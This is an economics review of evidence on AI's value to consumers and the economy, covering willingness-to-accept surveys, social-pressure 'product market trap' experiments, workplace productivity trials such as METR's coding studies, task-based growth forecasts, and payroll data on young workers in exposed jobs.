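The mean is almost 11 times the median. For a national total, the mean is the right figure because a large gain to one person counts in full. The median is a better guide to the typical user, who would accept about $10, half the price of a $20 subscription, to give up every AI tool for a month. If every user had the median valuation, the total would be about $16 billion.

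Most of the value therefore comes from a minority of users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents refused even $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, these respondents contribute $60 to the mean, nearly half of it. The half of users who would take $11.48 or less contribute at most $5.74, or under 5%. The median valuation is about $37 higher among regular users than among infrequent ones, while a college degree makes no clear difference.

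The evidence on the most enthusiastic users is thin. With seven possible offers, only about 270 people would have seen the $500 one, so roughly 33 people refused it. The fitted curve also uses answers to smaller offers, but the survey doesn't show whether those 33 would have accepted $1,000. If the top 12% would want $1,000 on average, the total rises by $83 billion. If the offers had stopped at $200, the total would have been at least $50 billion lower. Some limit is necessary, because otherwise a few people who say they would not give up AI for a million dollars could determine the result, but the choice of limit is partly arbitrary.

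Careless answers also matter more than in an ordinary poll. If one respondent in ten clicked at random, half of them would refuse the offer whatever its size. The random answers would add about $25 to the mean, twice what these respondents' true answers would add if they value AI like everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check or answered exceptionally fast, which reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out.

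The comparison with 2025 has a problem of its own. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, gives the raw answers behind an average valuation of $98:

| Offer for one month | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would keep AI | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

About 44% of these users would have given up AI for a dollar. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of $98 and a median between $3 and $4, which match the figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for July 2025. Both sets of figures probably come from the same survey answers, although Collis dates them to the end of 2024. If so, the earlier estimate counted values only up to $400, and the later one up to $500. The higher limit alone would then explain at least $12 of the $26.50 rise in the mean, because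 the 12% who refused $500 each count for another $100. The median, which doesn't depend on the limit, more than tripled, from $3.39 to $11.48. Typical users therefore came to value AI more, but the total value probably grew by less than the published figures suggest.

The best-known early estimate also uses the $98 figure. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a newspaper article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson put the surplus at $97 billion for 2024. This is lower than the $116 billion only because it is based on an assumed 82.3 million users.

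### How far to trust the answers

Nobody in the survey lost access to AI or received the money. Collis notes that when researchers made real offers to Facebook users, the valuations were 3.5 times as high as the hypothetical ones, so the AI figures could be too low. Reviews of such surveys for other goods have more often found that hypothetical values are too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any such bias should be similar in each wave, which makes the trend more reliable than the level. This is reasonable as long as the waves used the same offers.

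The $172 billion is based on what people would accept to give up AI, not what they would pay for it. People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, on average about three times as much for ordinary private goods, according to a 2002 review by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell. Willingness to accept is the natural measure for people who already have AI, but the resulting figure is likely to look large next to what people spend on other products.

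The respondents came from Prolific, a paid-survey website, and may use AI more than other AI users do, which would raise the mean. The count of users leaves out everyone over 64, even though the survey included older people, and this lowers the total. Respondents may also not have thought about the AI inside search engines and customer service, which would lower it further. The one-month period could raise or lower the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people might want more than twelve times the monthly amount to give up AI for a year. But a year would also give them time to find other ways of doing the same tasks.

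Almost half of the respondents use AI in their jobs. A programmer who refuses $500 to give up AI for a month may be thinking of how falling behind would affect her salary. That is a real private benefit, but some of it could also appear in her employer's profits or in productivity data, so adding the figures together would count that part twice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not done a full welfare analysis. They leave out AI companies' gains and losses, and wider effects such as addiction, loss of expertise and faster scientific discovery. They compare their total with consumer revenue, which they put at $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025, and conclude that users get most of the benefit. This is consistent with Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the value they create. Collis puts the users' share at 93% for 2024. But this comparison treats the companies' revenue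 as their gain, when several were spending more than they earned.

### When being left out is the reason to use a product

A respondent who considers giving up AI for a month has to imagine doing so while her colleagues and classmates keep it. She might ask for $200 in compensation because AI makes her life $200 better, or because being the only person without it would leave her $200 worse off than if AI did not exist. The survey would record a $200 benefit in either case.

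Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, showed that this difference can turn a gain into a loss. A product market trap is a situation in which people use a product because others do, though they would prefer that it did not exist. To look for one, they compared two measures of a user's benefit:

individual surplus = value of using it while others do − value of not using it while others do

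product market surplus = value of using it while others do − value if nobody uses it

The two are equal if non-users don't care how many other people use the product. If non-users suffer from being left out, individual surplus is larger because it counts avoiding that suffering as a benefit.

In 2023 the researchers ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with American college students. They first asked users how much money they would want in exchange for deactivating their own account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They then asked how much users would want if all participating students at the university had also been offered money to stop. Finally, each user chose between keeping things as they were and deactivating every participant's account, including her own. If she chose deactivation, the researchers worked out how much she would pay for it; if not, they worked out how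 much compensation she would want for it. They told students that real payments could depend on their answers, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

| Average value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To users, if others keep using it | $55 | $47 |
| To users, if others are also asked to stop | $39 | $37 |
| To users, compared with everyone stopping | −$24 | −$6 |
| To non-users, compared with everyone stopping | −$65 | −$39 |

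The average TikTok user gained $55 by the standard measure, but would have paid $24 to switch TikTok off for everyone. The $79 difference between these values is how much worse off a user would be as the only one without TikTok than on a campus where nobody had it. Non-users were willing to pay even more to switch it off for everyone, which is direct evidence that use by others harmed them.

The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. In an earlier draft, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) reported that the median user's product market surplus was −$10 for TikTok but +$10 for Instagram, so a minority with strong feelings made Instagram's average negative, much as a minority of enthusiasts makes AI's average high. People's answers also depended on how the question was asked. Sixty percent of TikTok users put a negative value on its existence when money was involved, but only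 33% said they would prefer a world without it.

Many students also declined to join the deactivation study. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed. Instagram users who declined were less likely to wish Instagram didn't exist (39%, against 57% of those who joined). The mass deactivation never happened, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. Participants in the Instagram experiment had put the chance of reaching that target at about 45% on average, so they had some reason to take the choice seriously.

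Bursztyn and colleagues put the same questions to users of map apps to check whether the students simply disliked big technology companies or phones. These users valued everyone having maps less than having maps themselves, which may reflect some general dislike, but both values were clearly positive. Among users who wished Instagram did not exist, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out when explaining why they still used it. For TikTok the figure was 40%.

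### How large the correction would have to be

The same reasoning shows how much harm from being left out would cancel AI's $172 billion. Suppose that, because others use AI, every adult aged 18 to 64 would be worse off by *L* dollars a month if she did not use it herself. The 91 million non-users actually suffer this loss. For the 115 million users it is part of the valuation they gave in the survey, so it has to come off:

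monthly total = 115.33 million × ($124.50 − *L*) − 90.96 million × *L*

The total is about $123 billion a year when *L* is $20 and reaches zero when *L* is about $70. In the TikTok study, the corresponding losses over four weeks were $79 for users and $65 for non-users, so a loss large enough to cancel the benefit is conceivable. But that study looked at students and a social network, and people aren't left out of conversations because they don't use a chatbot. Some non-users may even gain from AI, for example if it makes the services they buy cheaper, so *L* could be negative. The valuation surveys don't measure *L*, which matters as much to the result as the valuations do.

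### Parents who fear their children will fall behind

In the closest test for AI, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) asked American parents of teenagers how much they would give up for a three-month premium subscription, worth $60, to a leading AI model for their child's schoolwork. The model had none of the restrictions that some educational tools have, such as giving hints instead of answers.

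Each parent stated the most she would pay for a subscription if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in her state used AI. For one parent in a hundred, the researchers then drew a random cash bonus. If her stated amount was higher than the bonus, she got the subscription, and otherwise she got the cash. A parent who exaggerated could get a subscription she valued less than the money, so it was best to answer honestly.

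Parents were willing to pay roughly $28 when 80% of other teenagers used AI, over 60% more than the roughly $17 they would pay when 20% did. Each 10-percentage-point increase in use by others added $1.83 on average.

All 993 parents in this experiment read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. About half also read about a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which students who had used unrestricted AI later did nearly 20% worse on a quantitative test without it. On average, reading this moved parents from thinking that AI improves such skills to thinking that it harms them. The amount they would pay fell by only 36 cents, well within the range of chance, but the share who would prefer that no student use AI rose from 44% to 57%.

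Bursztyn and colleagues call this a rat race. A parent may think AI will weaken her child's reasoning and still buy it, because the immediate harm to her child of competing without it seems worse. The pressure on her to buy it grows as more people do.

A more innocent explanation is that parents take other people's use as a sign that the AI model is good. If so, parents who are told that use is common should rate it more highly and be less willing to ban it. Follow-up experiments found no significant effect on either. The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect, but this explanation does not seem to account for most of the increase.

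The finding that warnings don't reduce demand is less secure. In a second experiment with 999 parents, Bursztyn and colleagues left out the sentence about AI's benefits, and the same warning cut the amount parents would pay by about $4, or nearly a fifth. The published version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026), adds a test with a stronger warning, which also reduced average demand. In both tests, though, parents still offered more when more of their children's peers used AI, so the warnings did not remove the pressure to keep up.

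It is hard to say how many parents are trapped into letting their children use AI because other students do. In the main experiment, 458 of the 993 parents (46%) would have preferred that no student use AI, even though their own child used it at least occasionally. Many of them gave reasons other than pressure to keep up with others. Some allowed AI only for hobbies or under supervision, and others said they could not control what their child did. About 20% of the 458, or 9% of all parents, did cite that pressure. Bursztyn and colleagues regard this as a minimum, since people do not always write down their full motives.

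The exact size of the peer effect is also open to doubt. Half of the parents failed a question about how the payment worked and could not continue, so the results describe people who are good at following instructions. In almost every region covered, at least 70% of teenagers already used AI, so for the 20% scenario parents had to imagine a much lower level of use that was already in the past. Parents who saw four scenarios side by side may also have felt they should give four different answers. This is less of a concern because a smaller experiment that showed each parent only one scenario produced a similar effect.

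### Why adoption is not the same as approval

If these results are right, anxiety about AI can increase its use. A worker who fears that colleagues with AI will outperform her has a reason to subscribe, and she would ask for more money to give it up. Her fear would then raise user numbers, company revenue and estimates of consumer surplus, even if she would prefer that nobody had the technology. The 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's products every week have shown only that they prefer using them to going without while others use them. They may still prefer a world without AI, so use can rise while public opinion of AI worsens.

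Harm to non-users also affects how companies can compete. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that a company can then raise demand by making it worse to go without its product instead of improving the product. An advertisement warning people that rivals who use AI will take their jobs could do this, whether or not the warning is true.

But schools are unusually competitive, which limits how far the parents' answers apply elsewhere. Grades and university places depend on how a student ranks against others. If AI raises everyone's marks equally, nobody's rank improves, and no benefit offsets any loss of skill. Most chatbot use isn't competitive in this way. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 83% of users looked for information with AI, and a person who asks for a recipe or a translation gains about as much whether or not her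 neighbours do the same.

Paid work falls in between. If two freelancers both use AI to bid for the same contract, neither may gain an advantage over the other. But if they also finish the work sooner or do it better, the client benefits, even when every freelancer has the same tools. An employee competing for a single promotion is closer to the students' position. The share of AI's value that comes from keeping up with others probably varies widely between occupations, and neither the parents' experiment nor the consumer surveys measured it.

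Even within education, parents distinguished between products. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 202 parents about Khanmigo, a tutoring system that guides students through problems, and Photomath, an app that solves them. Demand for both rose at similar rates as more other children used them, but 56% of parents wanted to ban AI maths solvers, compared with 39% for structured tutors. Competitive pressure can therefore raise demand both for products most parents would ban and for products most would accept, and sales figures alone would not distinguish between them.

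## Experiments on tasks, and the models that scale them up to an economy

Sales figures and valuation surveys depend on people's beliefs about what AI does for them, which can be wrong. Researchers can measure the effect more directly when people are assigned at random, or nearly so, to work with or without AI. Most such studies find that AI helps. But the results range from a 19% loss of speed to gains of more than 50%, and many of the best-known studies tested models that are now several generations old.

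### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a business software company. Of these agents, 1,636 gained access to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies while they chatted with customers.

Managers chose who joined each training session, so access to the assistant was not random. The researchers therefore compared each agent's change in output with the change among agents who did not yet have the assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, while those who never got it resolved 1.7, but the first group was already faster before they got it, at 2.0 an hour. The estimated gain falls from 24% to 15% once the estimate accounts for differences between individual agents.

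Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best agents gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. But managers might have picked agents to get the assistant who were about to improve anyway. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues made another estimate based on when an agent's team first got the assistant, rather than when the agent did, and found an even larger gain. A small randomised pilot gave similar results, although they had no data on its control group and had to compare the pilot's users with all the other agents.

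The Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran a larger, fully randomised trial and found much smaller effects on speed. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January and February 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 2,895 of 5,940 new agents an assistant based on its Qwen models, which diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Agents with access identified problems 7.9% faster, but their whole chats were only 1.1% shorter, about 5 seconds out of nearly 8 minutes. Their customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

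The effect was small partly because agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that actually using the assistant shortened chats by 4.1%, about half the 8.5% reduction at the software company. Alibaba's agents sometimes had to wait for a seller or for approval of a refund, and a faster diagnosis doesn't shorten that wait. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose.

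### Software development

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial with a negative result. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

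The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. A task that took an hour without AI would have taken them about 71 minutes with it, but they would have thought it took 48.

The sample was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. These programmers also averaged five years' experience on their projects, so they probably needed less help than most people. The result is therefore a poor guide to programmers in general, but a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time AI saves them.

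METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that carry out many steps on their own. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero.

Better tools probably explain part of the change, but METR considers the new data very weak evidence of how large the improvement was. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is, so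 METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on unreliable self-reports. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The 2025 estimate covers the period in which METR's first trial measured a slowdown, although for different people. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

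The largest study of 2026 tools is observational. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between January and April. They estimated that engineers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar tool, completed about 24% more pull requests (sets of changes to shared code) than they would have otherwise. The engineers chose whether to use the tools, so the estimate depends on how accurately the study predicted what they would have done without them. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, sells one of the two products.

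### Breast cancer screening

The largest randomised trial with results in 2026, a Swedish trial called MASAI, tested image recognition rather than a language model. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Alex Imas, summarises the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, AI helped to decide which X-rays needed a second reading.

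In a screening trial, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without AI, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which screening had missed, numbered 82 with AI and 93 without, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed the women, and only longer follow-up can settle this. The women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used, so the result shows little about chatbots. It is still unusually good evidence of a benefit, because the trial measured patients' health as well as the time saved.

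### When help today lowers scores tomorrow

In the customer-support and programming trials, researchers mostly measured work that people did while they had AI. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested what happened afterwards, in the experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues described to parents. In autumn 2023, they randomly assigned nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school to practise maths with one of two tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4, or with only their books and notes. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while the other followed teachers' instructions and gave hints instead of answers.

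Students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, and those with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had never had it. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both versions successful.

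The ordinary version gave correct answers only about half the time, so a 2026 model would probably raise practice scores further. But it might not do less damage, because students would have even less reason to work anything out themselves.

Adults can also learn less when they use AI. Imas describes an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. The AI group had finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Engineers who asked AI to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it do the whole task, though they may simply have been more interested in learning.

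Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) found a more mixed result in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem, and some of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants, but most of the gap returned in a follow-up exercise without AI. People who had relied heavily on AI did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also put sustained effort into the first task.

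Some workers do learn from AI. When the assistant at the software company went down unexpectedly, the support agents still worked faster than they had before they got it. Those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the largest gains. The company had trained the assistant on the chats of its best agents, so following its advice may have given the others practice in a way that copying the answer to an equation does not.

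### Why gains on tasks do not simply add up

Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a programmer's week and AI halves that time. The same week's work now takes 85% as long, so she can produce about 18% more. Even if AI made coding instant, she could produce only 43% more unless meetings, testing and approvals also got faster.

Some of the time saved also turns into work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros, a company that sells tools for tracking engineering work. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. AI may still have done more good than harm, because a large percentage increase in a small number of bugs may matter less than the extra code.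 But a study that counts only finished code would leave out the added reviewing, bugs and incidents.

Workers may also keep the time they save. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a brief for the International Labour Organization, describes a survey of 5,512 workers in South Korea. Those who used generative AI at work said it saved them 3.8% of their working time on average, but people who saved more time did not report producing much more. They mostly used the time for breaks and other tasks. A less tiring day benefits workers and belongs in net public benefit, even though it adds nothing to output.

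Extra output can be a burden when other people have to process it. According to Imas, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. Readers now have more bad books to sort through, but Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that readers could still gain overall because some of the additional books are good. The burden may be worse in offices, because an employee can't ignore her manager's long AI-written memo as easily as a reader can ignore a novel.

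Finally, the tasks in experiments are often unlike ordinary work. In a 2023 experiment, programmers built a simple web server about 56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues point out that most programming is nothing like this and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. Researchers who study real work have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, made such estimates for engineers using Codex and warns that they overstate the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

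### From tasks to the whole economy

When economists estimate what gains on tasks add up to across the economy, they usually start from a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a country spends 1% of its national income on reviewing contracts and AI makes each review 20% cheaper, the same reviews will cost 0.8% of national income, which frees 0.2% for other uses. Hulten showed that in an efficient economy, multiplying the task's share of national income by the percentage saved gives the right answer for a small change, however complicated the links between industries are. People will also buy more contract reviews and less of something else, but moving a few dollars around adds almost nothing if the last dollar was already worth about the same in every use.

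Adding up the savings on every task gives

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Two papers from 2024 used this formula to forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Daron Acemoglu forecast 0.66%, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel forecast 6.8%, about ten times as much. Both papers calculated the share of tasks affected by multiplying the share that AI could help with by the fraction of those that companies would find profitable to automate. They calculated the average cost saving by multiplying the saving on labour by labour's share of the cost.

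The inputs in the table come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows what Acemoglu's formula gives if only that one input changes to Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
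| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | |

In Acemoglu's version, AI affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks (20% × 23%) and saves 14.4% of their cost (27% × 53.5%). In Aghion and Bunel's, it affects 30% of tasks and saves 22.8%. The share of tasks exposed to AI makes the largest difference, since changing it alone triples Acemoglu's result. The two papers' estimates of how much AI saves on a task are much closer, and this is the only one of these inputs that workplace experiments measure directly, so even a perfect experiment on customer support or coding would have settled little of the disagreement.

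Both forecasts rest on old evidence. Acemoglu's 27% was the average of a 14% gain reported in an early draft of the GPT-3 customer-support study and a 40% saving in a 2023 experiment on writing with ChatGPT. His estimate that 23% of exposed tasks were worth automating came from research on image recognition. Both papers were written before agents could work for hours on their own.

### The newest estimates

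In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a version of the same formula to describe three scenarios up to 2030, without saying how likely each one is. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September. Anthropic sells AI and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the least dramatic scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
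|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or companies use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain each time | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| **Gain in total factor productivity** | **0.7%** | **3.1%** | **13.4%** |
| **Gain in GDP** | **1.6%** | **8.3%** | **32%** |

In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%. The 0.6 is labour's share of national income, and the 0.45 is the 57% gain written as a natural logarithm. The full model gives slightly less because Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. When AI makes some tasks very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, and the tasks that AI hasn't improved limit further gains. In the extreme scenario, this lowers the result from 14.4% to 13.4%.

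GDP rises by more than productivity because companies also invest in more equipment. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030, but nearly one in five workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do, and the median answers produced results close to those of the substantial scenario.

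In the modest scenario, productivity grows about as much in six years as Acemoglu expected it to in ten. Wachter and Wachter calculate that investors need an extra 5.4% of GDP to break even, which falls between the modest and substantial scenarios.

Evidence on AI use so far gives some support to lower estimates of its spread. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that people use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but that fewer than half of workers have adopted it in most of them. Measures of which tasks AI could help with explain only part of the differences in adoption. A forecast that takes the first row of the table from such measures and assumes use will follow quickly may therefore be too high, at least for the next few years.

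Better predictions of AI's abilities might not narrow the range much either. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

### What the formula leaves out

The basic formula counts only savings on work that people already do. Someone applying it to electricity in 1890 would have included cheaper lighting and factory power but not refrigerators or radio. Korinek and colleagues allow for new tasks that employ displaced workers, but in their model these tasks mainly affect how much of the gain goes to labour and do not add new kinds of products. They also leave out the value people get from using AI at home.

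AI could also speed up research, which would raise productivity in every industry that uses the results. Korinek and colleagues add this to their model and find a surprisingly small effect. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take years to accumulate. They think the true effect is probably larger, since the model omits some of the ways faster research could lead to more automation, which could speed up research again.

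Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. It counts a saving the same way whether a company uses AI to diagnose illness or to write more manipulative advertisements. In 2024, Acemoglu used figures from the social media experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues to calculate that, if AI led to similarly harmful new products, they could add about 2% to GDP while making people worse off by the equivalent of about 0.7%.

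Hulten's theorem also assumes that the resources AI frees go straight to other good uses, so the formula leaves out transition costs such as the months a replaced clerk spends looking for work.

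## Firm and worker data: who has gained and who has lost

Company surveys, payrolls and tax records can show whether companies have used the time AI saves to produce more, and how their workers have fared. Most companies outside the AI industry report little change. Workers in their early twenties have lost ground in the jobs that AI can do best, but economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

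### What companies report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. Their broad definition of AI included robots and image processing. The most common use was generating text, which 41% of firms did. A US Census Bureau survey from December 2025 found that only 18% of American businesses used AI, so such figures depend heavily on the survey's questions and on which firms respond.

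Over the previous three years, 89% of executives saw no effect from AI on their firm's sales per employee, and more than 90% saw none on its employment. The average effect was a 0.29% gain in sales per employee and almost no change in jobs. These averages are rough because executives chose from five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every effect larger than 5% as 7.5%. If AI had made a few firms 30% more productive, the average would leave out most of their gain.

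The same executives expected much larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% on average and cutting employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a 2.3% gain in productivity and a 1.2% fall in jobs, while American employees thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives probably know more about their firms' plans, and their past forecasts of sales and staffing have been fairly accurate. But forecasting AI's effect also means guessing what the firm would have done without it, which nobody can check afterwards.

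The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, although AI's effects are still unclear in aggregate data. Earnings calls record what managers want investors to hear. A manager who credits AI with a saving may be right, or may prefer that explanation to admitting that the company had hired too many people.

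Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, looked at financial results instead. He removed seven technology giants from the S&P 500 and found that profit margins and revenue per worker at the other 493 companies were roughly flat. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes his conclusion that AI has brought no financial payoff to corporate America outside the technology sector. That description is loose, because the 493 still include Oracle and several chip makers. Even so, his result fits what the executives told Yotzov and colleagues.

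### Gains that accounts can miss

Flat margins show that shareholders have not gained much, but customers may have. Suppose an insurance administrator with 50 employees handles 100,000 claims a year at $100 each. It takes in $10 million and spends $9 million. AI then lets the same staff handle 110,000 claims at no extra cost. Its rivals have AI too, so competition pushes the price down to about $91.

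| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handled | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Price per claim | $100 | $90.91 |
| Revenue per employee | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Profit margin | 10% | 10% |

Neither of Slok's measures has changed, yet customers save about $909,000 a year on the original 100,000 claims alone. Yotzov and colleagues define productivity as the *volume* of sales per employee, which would count the extra claims. But an executive who thinks of sales in dollars would still report no change.

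Company accounts can also make a transfer look like a gain. If the administrator had no rivals, it could dismiss five people, keep its price the same and report higher margins and revenue per worker, partly at the expense of the people it dismissed. Financial results are therefore weak evidence of the total gain unless someone also tracks what happens to the customers and former employees.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

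The most detailed evidence on employees comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a rating of the extent to which language models could do or speed up a job's tasks.

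Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025.

Employment grew among older workers in the same occupations, by about 10% for people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups. Total employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses from AI. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. British firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues similarly expected about two-thirds of their AI-related job cuts to come from hiring less.

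Some details suggest that AI is involved. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude mainly to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no similar decline where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Beginners may be easier to replace because AI is good at textbook knowledge, while older colleagues also know things they learned on the job. However, a general slowdown in hiring would also hurt the young most, since they are the ones looking for a first job. Base pay has barely responded so far, even for new hires, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

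The 19% measures how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell behind their employment in other jobs, not the share who lost work. If there are 100 young workers in each group and ten move from exposed jobs to other jobs, the groups become 90 and 110. Employment in exposed jobs is then 18% behind, although everyone still has a job. Shifts like this may explain much of the gap at ADP's clients, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. But employment in every older age group grew over the same period, so young workers still fared worse than older ones. Those who moved may also have ended up with lower pay or worse prospects, which a headcount doesn't measure.

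The size of the gap also depends on the method. A simple comparison of the most and least exposed occupations gives a shortfall of 18 percentage points for young workers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, it drops to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work too brings it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. It isn't clear which estimate is best. If something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, a smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure.

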